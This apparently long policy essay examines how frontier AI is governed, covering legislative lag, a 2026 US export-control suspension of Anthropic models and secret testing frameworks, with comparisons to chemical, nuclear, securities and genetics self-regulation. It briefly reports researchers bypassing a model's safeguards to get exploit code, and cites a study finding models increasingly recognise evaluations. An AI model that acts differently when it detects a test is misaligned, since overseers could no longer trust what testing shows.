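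Company thresholds also become outdated, as Anthropic found with its tests of biological knowledge and its lower threshold for automated research. The company could replace these measures within weeks, which a legislature cannot do. But it needed nobody else's agreement, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a threshold was outdated or just inconvenient. The slower legislative process at least gives critics time to object.

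### Can a law be built to keep up?

A legislature can shorten the lag by stating a general duty and letting another body write the details. The EU did this with the AI Act and its Code of Practice. The Commission can also designate models below the Act's computing threshold, so it does not have to wait for an amendment when a small model turns out to be dangerous. California's legislators considered a weaker version of this power for SB 53. The attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers, but only a new law could have brought them under the rules. CSIS judges that this approach would have been slower than the EU's but more democratic.

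Delegation can also shift a delay to a later stage instead of removing it. The EU's high-risk duties depended on standards that were late, and the Code of Practice came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The legislature also gives up control over how much risk is acceptable, which is the most important question. Just Security criticizes the Act and its compliance guidance for not specifying how far a developer must reduce a risk, which in practice leaves the decision to the company.

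Lawmakers could also tie duties to what a model does in tests. A rule for any model that can carry out a complete attack on a company network would remain relevant however cheaply developers learned to build one. But a developer would not know which duties apply until it had paid to train the model. The approach also relies on tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake. A model that recognises a test might fail to trigger a duty that should apply.

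OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested pretraining loss as a shared measure for setting limits. It is available before the later stages of training and is harder to saturate than a test with a maximum score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but warns that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic fears that a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to push reinforcement learning harder, even though it has its own safety problems. The example of GPT-4o and o3 supports this objection, because a limit based on loss would have treated them as nearly equal. A law could reduce the problem by using computing power or loss to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide which duties apply. It would still miss a dangerous model that fell below the threshold for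 testing.

Legislators also rarely return to a law once they have passed it, a weakness that review dates address. Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to favour decisions that people can correct later, and a scheduled review applies that idea to the law itself. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from January 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them. A sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, puts more pressure on them to act, but in a divided legislature the opponents of a rule could end it just by preventing a vote. Even an ordinary review reopens old compromises and gives companies another chance to weaken duties they dislike.

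These designs mainly shorten the time it takes to update a rule or put it into practice. In California, 19 of the 23 months went by before there was a rule to update, and Congress still has not agreed on one. A legislature has to agree at least once before it can delegate a standard, choose a test or set a review date.

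## What happens when government intervenes at the speed of a release?

A president can act without waiting for Congress if an existing law already grants the power. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, three days after their release and 66 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model of that class. California took 23 months to go from its first frontier AI bill to a law in force. The department was faster because it used a power Congress had created for exports, which let it skip the slowest step, agreeing on a rule for AI.

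### Testing by agreement

Until that June, the US government had relied on developers' cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have let government testers examine their models before release since 2024, under a programme that began during Joe Biden's presidency. The James Madison Institute reports that other leading developers joined them in 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, CAISI's testers focus on national security risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons.

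Under the first two agreements, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. A developer that disagreed with CAISI's findings could still release its model.

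Some opponents of regulation wanted to build on this arrangement. The James Madison Institute cites a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers agree to give CAISI access to any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before its release. The government could then identify threats and coordinate a response without new legislation.

### From 90 days to 30

In May the White House had a draft order that would have made early government access more formal while keeping it voluntary. President Trump declined to sign it on 21 May, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409. Davis Wright Tremaine compared the two texts and found that the only substantive difference was a cut in the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

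The difference between a 90-day and a 30-day review matters because frontier developers are often only a few months apart. The review comes before a developer gives the model to its first outside partners. To complete a 90-day review before launching Project Glasswing on 7 April, Anthropic would have had to give the government Mythos Preview by 7 January. With a 30-day review, it could have waited until 8 March. A 90-day wait could use up a leading company's whole lead, including its lead over Chinese rivals that would not be waiting. But a shorter review gives testers less time, and the Congressional Research Service says one possible weakness of the order is that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

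Under the order, published in the Federal Register, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model next. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests only for hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology. CAISI could still test such a model under the older agreements.

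Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, secured the clause in Section 3 disclaiming any mandatory licence because he feared that the largest laboratories would capture a licensing system. The administration gave up little by agreeing. An essay in Just Security argues that officials could lawfully have created a licence only by invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new law from Congress.

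The clause also limits only what Section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves every power that departments already had by law, including Commerce's power over exports. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the events of the following weeks a stark contradiction of the order. They contradicted its spirit, but its text did not prohibit them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Mythos Preview |
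|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 21 May | Trump declines to sign the draft order | 44 |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 63 |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 |
| 26 June | Commerce allows some use of Mythos 5; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to selected partners | 80 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts its controls | 84 |
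| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release | 92 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary framework | 116 |

Fable 5 became available to the public 53 days before the framework was due. Even if officials had finished the framework on the day Trump signed the order, a full 30-day review starting then would have ended on 2 July, more than three weeks after the launch.

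### Three days after the launch

In the weeks before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic worked with US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon researchers then reported a way around those safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon was one of Anthropic's launch partners in Project Glasswing, so officials had reason to take the report seriously. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House on Friday 12 June.

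Officials first made a frantic effort to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article based on accounts from anonymous officials. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), which carries the same reporting, adds that officials had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

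One senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". People close to Anthropic dispute the official account, according to We Got This Covered. The discussions were short by either account, because Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 that afternoon.

The restriction on foreign nationals took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone worldwide. With a few weeks' notice, the company might have been able to start checking identities and keep serving Americans.

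The Commerce Department includes both CAISI, which had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, and the office that administers export controls, which forced them off the market afterwards. The testing agreement did not give CAISI the power to stop a launch or assure Anthropic that a model would stay available.

### What officials knew, and what Anthropic found later

Anthropic objected that the department's letter gave no specific details and that the department had supplied only verbal evidence. It said that, from what it had seen, the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new frontier releases, because every developer's safeguards have some similar weakness. It did not object to the government having the power to block releases, but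 wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic later tested its claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the flaws. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any capability that Amazon's report had demonstrated. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

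But officials did not have those results on 12 June. Anthropic had spent two months warning that a model like Mythos Preview could be very dangerous without robust safeguards. A major partner then reported a flaw in them, the NSA backed the report, and the company would not promise to withdraw the model while everyone investigated. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sacks, who had not wanted a licensing system, supported the decision and expected Anthropic to resolve the problem easily.

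The administration may also have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed the model. This would help explain why they chose a limit on foreigners, which makes little sense as a response to a bypass that an American criminal could use just as well. The claim rests on one anonymous source, and the officials' suspicion may be wrong.

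These considerations make a good case for a brief emergency pause but a weaker one for an 18-day shutdown, because testing whether other models could do the same things should not take that long. Using export control also had drawbacks for security. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, called it "very poorly suited" because it kept foreign governments from using the models when allies were supposed to use them for cyber defence. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), which quotes her, adds that the European Commission had only recently gained access. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers complained publicly that the ban was hampering their defensive work.

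The Irish Times also reported that the Pentagon and other US agencies kept using Anthropic's most advanced models. This is consistent with the letter, which concerned foreign access rather than all use, though critics could take it as a sign that officials did not think the models were dangerous.

Axios saw a commercial danger in the episode because foreign governments and companies might decide not to depend on American AI. The president had delayed his order because he wanted to protect the country's lead over China, but a foreign customer that lost a model overnight now had a reason to consider a Chinese model with open weights, which the US government cannot switch off.

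### Is using a model an export?

The department sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials send such letters fairly regularly, for instance to stop sales of semiconductor equipment to particular Chinese buyers. They had never used one so broadly. Anyone could use Fable 5 without a licence on Friday morning, and by evening the restriction covered every foreign national in the world.

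Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers check the two provisions it cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this citation odd, because the department applied the limit to all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

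Even if the models count as controlled technology, the government has to show that someone exported them. The regulations treat a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as having exported it to that person's home country, which is called a "deemed export". The dispute is over whether answering a prompt releases any technology. A user of Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights, design or source code. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

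The department could answer that users can extract part of a model's ability through distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can slowly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat handing over the running version as a deemed export of the source. By the same reasoning, giving users access to a model probably should not count as a deemed export just because they could distill it. This argument doesn't cover an employee who handles the weights directly, who probably does receive the technology.

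Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that the department could instead rely on individual answers, some of which might contain information that the regulations already control, such as instructions needed to make a restricted item. The department would then not have to show that access to the model is a release. But in its letter, the department named the two models and identified no such answers. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights in the export regulations, which might have given the department a stronger legal basis, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

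The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gives a court less reason to rule on the directive. The next company to receive such a letter may be no more certain of its rights than Anthropic was, and would have to choose between obeying at once and risking penalties to challenge the letter in court.

### The terms of the return

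Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a group of approved US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging and passed them to an older model, which meant more interruptions for users. Anthropic made this change even though it maintained that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work.

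Anthropic also committed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models, according to Lutnick's letter as described in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic did not meet its commitments or circumstances changed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

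Anthropic offered the government more than the early access described in the June order. The offer included early access to its safeguards as well as its models, staff to work beside the government's evaluators, a significant amount of computing power, and its threat reports before publication. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic had its own reasons to want better government testing. Still, it made the offer while a department controlled whether it could sell its best product. When the order came out, Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Control over sales gave officials more leverage than early access did.

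Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" describes what had happened to this model fairly well, although no law required Anthropic to get approval for a release and the order of 2 June had disclaimed any such requirement.

### When a request is hard to refuse

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. He told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). In its milder public notice, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that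 the administration had approved a broad one.

A company might agree to a request it could legally refuse because refusing could bring a more costly order. Suppose the delay costs the company *c*, an order would cost it *L*, and refusing leads to an order with probability *q*. Agreeing has the lower expected cost whenever *c* < *qL*. If 12 days of limited sales cost 12 units and the company sees a one-in-four chance of an order, it should agree if the order would cost more than 48 units. A recall can easily cost several times as much per day as a delay because customers have already built the model into their work. The company also can't know how long a recall will last. Officials don't have to threaten a company to get it to agree. After 12 June, every developer had a reason to raise its estimate of *q*.

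The Center for American Progress argues that this amounts to a licensing system without a statute. It has no direct evidence of why OpenAI agreed, and the company may have had other reasons. OpenAI had restricted models for security work before and may have partly shared the government's concern, though Altman's comments suggest that it would not have limited this launch on its own. The think tank also accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Anthropic, and that the action may have been legitimate. It mainly objects to the absence of limits. It points out that under secret rules, officials could give one political party's organisation early access to a model and deny it to the other's, or hold back a company whose competitor the president's family had invested in. Both cases are hypothetical, but the public would have trouble detecting either.

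Such pressure can also do some good. An administration that asks every developer to wait for testing, and can punish those that refuse, might achieve without legislation what the fine did in the earlier two-company example. But the fine worked because both companies knew what would trigger it and that it applied equally to both. In June a developer could not have known that a narrow bypass would take its product off the market, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Anthropic found that the model could identify the same flaws. A penalty that falls on only one company sends customers to its rivals and does little to encourage restraint across the industry.

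Some observers suspected that officials had singled Anthropic out. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk in February, during a dispute over how the military could use its models. The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggests that the administration was not interested only in Anthropic. But it treated the two companies differently. OpenAI accepted a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after declining one. A published rule would have let outsiders judge whether the companies' conduct or their politics explained the difference.

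Punishing a refusal can also make developers less open. Voluntary testing depends on a company showing officials results that might look bad. If those results can lead to a recall, its lawyers have a reason to advise sharing less. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden identify a gentler form of pressure in the executive order itself. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* finds no penalty for staying out of the framework but advises developers that doing so might put them at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. A developer can weigh these losses in advance, which it could not do with the June directive.

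### The unpublished framework

By early July the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). On 3 August the White House announced that the unpublished framework was final, but it withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

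There is a reasonable argument for classifying the government's hacking tests. If they were published, developers could train models to pass them, and hostile states could learn which abilities worried the government most. But this argument applies only to the tests. The order calls for a "classified" benchmarking process in one paragraph and a "voluntary framework" in the next, without describing the framework as classified. Officials could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a developer can contest it without revealing the test questions.

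Secrecy also divides the industry. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read the framework, but that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that have read it can plan their launches around rules that newcomers have to guess. Sacks had opposed licensing because it might favour the biggest laboratories, and a secret framework can do much the same. A coalition from the political left and right has called for the framework to be published.

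Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued federal agencies over the secrecy, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government also reached an agreement with the group that month. But the administration later declined, in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

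Conner asked in October whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which published some of the best outside evidence on Mythos Preview and can do such work only if developers give it access. If the framework does restrict sharing, it could reduce the number of independent testers, even though it was meant to improve testing.

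The public record does not show which developers, if any, have used the framework since August. When a company releases a new model without government interference, outsiders cannot tell whether the model passed a review, the company declined one, or the model fell below the classified threshold.

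## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Other industries have divided the work of writing and enforcing safety rules between companies and government more openly than the White House did in 2026. American chemical makers wrote a code and let each company judge its own compliance. Nuclear utilities inspected one another's plants, with a federal regulator watching. Stockbrokers must belong to a private body that can expel them. Geneticists suspended some of their experiments until they had agreed on precautions, and official guidelines followed.

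### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the US trade association adopted its own version in October 1989. The industry needed to repair its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%, and in industry polls only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Nash notes that US trade associations have developed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

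The association wrote ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt them. The codes prescribed activities but not results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose the amount, and it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, without outside inspection, and its chief executive signed the form. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it expelled nobody for breaking the codes in the first decade.

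King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. The study followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. Between 130 and 160 of those firms were members.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, because a pound of one can be far more harmful than a pound of another. They divided the pounds emitted by the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal rules. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were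 above or below the prediction. This kept a plant from scoring badly just because it was large or in a branch with high emissions.

In the main comparison, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, which relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, found no significant difference. The data therefore give no sign that membership improved companies' performance, though they are not enough to establish that it made performance worse. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. Without that comparison, the association could have claimed credit for the fall in the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions, which dropped by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

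The firms that joined tended to be larger and better known, and they also polluted more than similar firms. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from membership, because joining makes it look like the other members. As long as outsiders can't tell them apart, it can benefit from the group's reputation without reducing its pollution.

The study explains little of the variation in how fast firms improved, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. It measured only emissions, although the codes also covered worker safety and emergency planning.

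In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King recounts that after some initial resistance the association changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a system to discipline and help companies that fell short. He saw signs that these changes were working, but later studies of outside certification, which became compulsory in 2005, are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data from 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents either.

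The programme may have done more to reduce accidents than to reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership improved safety. Careful companies might be more likely to join. To account for this, they used differences in the pressure that pollution regulators put on firms, which affects whether a firm joins but should not directly affect accidents at a particular plant.

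This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, a similar code for AI developers would probably do more to protect model weights from theft, which every company selling access already wants to prevent, than to stop criminals from using a model against strangers.

### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

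In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to stricter federal rules. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the main study of the institute, treats it as a surprising success of self-regulation. The title refers to the fact that, after Three Mile Island, each utility's future depended on the least competent operator in the country.

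The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. It described INPO as covering 66 sites and 26 utilities, with a major inspection of every site every two years. Each inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then writes a report. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it has avoided the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors.

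INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and reveals every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the conference's guests, INPO names only the plants that got a 1. The public never learns the grades. This secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it means outsiders can't check whether the inspectors are too lenient.

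The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, can see the grades and charges lower premiums for better plants. No utility had tried to leave INPO, and one that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. INPO cannot close a plant, but it reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can.

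Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, made INPO's reputation. The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC to shut the plant down. INPO's own account, in a letter that the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric Company (1988), forwarded to the NRC, is less flattering to the institute. INPO warned the company's top executives about declining performance in December 1984 and gave the plant the lowest grade a year later. The plant ran for another 15 months, until the NRC closed it on 31 March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on shift. The company had hired General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators, and these engineers reported them after complaints to the company's managers failed.

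INPO had much more influence once the plant was closed. An industry panel it had formed rejected the company's claim that the plant, not headquarters, was at fault. In December 1987 the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation until INPO's president insisted. The records described rubber-band fights and video games in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. In January INPO's president wrote to the chairman of a special committee of the company's board, blaming senior management and asking for copies to go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs.

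The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history, made up at most 0.5% of that total, so almost all the financial pressure came from being unable to run the plant.

American nuclear plants have become safer since INPO's founding. Emergency shutdowns are much less frequent, and the industry reports that its rate of radiation accidents has fallen sixfold since the 1980s. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because federal regulation became stricter over the same period. Lochbaum (2008), a critic of the industry's safety record, argues that INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the legal minimum must already have fallen below INPO's. He points to outages of more than a year at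 several plants, including Davis-Besse in Ohio, where leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. INPO had inspected these plants but had not corrected the decline in time.

### Securities: join or leave the business

Stockbrokers have much less choice about whether to take part. Congress authorised supervised self-regulation for much of the securities trade in 1938, and since 1983 nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has had to join an industry association. The only such association is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which took its present form in 2007 and has about 3,300 member firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. It can also change the rules, and it hears appeals from firms and people FINRA has punished.

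FINRA employs its own examiners, who don't work for rival brokers. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and bar an individual from working for any member. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion ends a firm's business with the public. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in compensation, partly for misleading customers and for outages that locked them out of their accounts. It was the largest penalty in FINRA's history.

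FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has missed some very large frauds. Allen Stanford's brokerage sold customers billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A 2009 review for FINRA's board found that several credible sources had warned FINRA or its predecessor years before the scheme collapsed. The fraud went unchecked partly because of doubt about whether the certificates were securities, and so within FINRA's remit. Bernard Madoff, who ran an even larger fraud, had held senior positions in the industry's self-regulatory bodies. The SEC, the federal agency that supervises FINRA, also failed to uncover his fraud despite receiving six substantive complaints about him, its inspector general found.

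There is also evidence that FINRA excludes too few people. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the disciplinary records of US financial advisers and found that about 7% had committed misconduct. Roughly half of those advisers lost their jobs afterwards, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

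FINRA's power to expel firms is under legal challenge. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The judges were concerned that a private organisation was exercising government power without enough supervision. Any AI body with similar powers would face the same objection.

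It is hard to measure how well FINRA works overall because almost every American broker that serves the public is a member, which leaves no similar group of non-members to compare them with. King and Lenox could make that comparison for the chemical association because joining it was optional.

### Genetic research: a pause that became official

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new infectious organism or spread cancer genes. In July 1974 a group of eleven leading researchers under Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The group also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid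 for much of the country's biological research, to write guidelines.

Nobody could enforce the request, but researchers appear to have respected it. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Low-risk work could be done in an ordinary laboratory, riskier work needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside, and the most dangerous experiments would stay off limits. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

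The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, similar to the biosafety levels on which Anthropic later modeled its AI safety levels. Universities set up committees to review experiments. A laboratory that broke the rules risked its federal funding, and in 1981 the NIH punished Martin Cline, a Los Angeles researcher who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approvals. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but companies generally said they complied. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

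Genetic research is the clearest example of scientists restraining themselves before any accident, and their restraint soon became an official rule. But it isn't clear that the restraint prevented harm. Later work suggested that most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. Agreement was also easier because the scientists discussed laboratory safety and largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

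Participants gave up little during the pause, which makes it a poor guide to AI. It lasted about seven months, covered only certain experiments and began when almost nobody was selling products made with the technique. A university researcher who waited might lose credit for a discovery, but not customers. Most American researchers also depended on a single funder, which could make a recommendation a condition of its grants. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, and the US government has no similar leverage over them.

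### Five conditions, and how AI compares

These cases suggest five conditions that help an industry police itself, though none of the four industries met all of them fully.

| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | FINRA | Genetic research | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Up to about 180 | 26 utilities in 2011 | About 3,300 | Many laboratories, but few leaders | Six in the White House accord |
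| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Moderate | Strong | Partial |
| Visible breaches | Emissions, but not effort | To inspectors and rival executives | To examiners, who miss some | To university committees | Release dates, but seldom the quality of testing |
| Power to exclude | Never used | Indirect, through insurance | Yes | Loss of federal grants | None |
| Regulator behind the industry | Did not enforce the codes | Yes | Yes | A funder | Tests by agreement; has intervened by order |

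The members of a small group, such as the 26 chief executives in the nuclear power industry, can watch one another. FINRA works with more than a hundred times as many members because the law requires them to join, so small numbers matter most where membership is voluntary. Frontier AI looks more like nuclear power because it has few leading companies. But a utility needs a federal licence to open a reactor in the United States, and it doesn't face foreign competitors offering a free alternative. Chinese AI developers can publish model weights that American companies can use, so an association of six US companies could cover most of the frontier and still fail to control access to the capability.

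Competition weakens the nuclear comparison further. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced economic competition between utilities. Most utilities served their own regions, so an engineer who learned a better maintenance routine at another company's plant didn't take customers from that company. But an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's training methods could learn things of great commercial value. Michael Bromwich, who ran the federal offshore drilling agency after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, expected the same problem if oil companies inspected one another's rigs. Anthropic cut evidence from METR's published assessment because of a similar concern.

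An AI body would therefore probably need full-time inspectors, as FINRA has, instead of staff on loan from rival companies. It would also have to pay them well. In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, and could match the salaries of nuclear engineers, but an AI body would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to care about one another's mistakes, but AI developers share theirs only partly. A catastrophe would very likely bring strict rules for every developer, but smaller failures can help competitors. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Nuclear and chemical companies also organised after disasters had turned the public against them, and there has been no AI disaster on the scale of Bhopal. King and Lenox warn that while fishermen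 who overfish lose their own catch, an industry that is only protecting its image can spend the money on public relations and leave the underlying problem alone.

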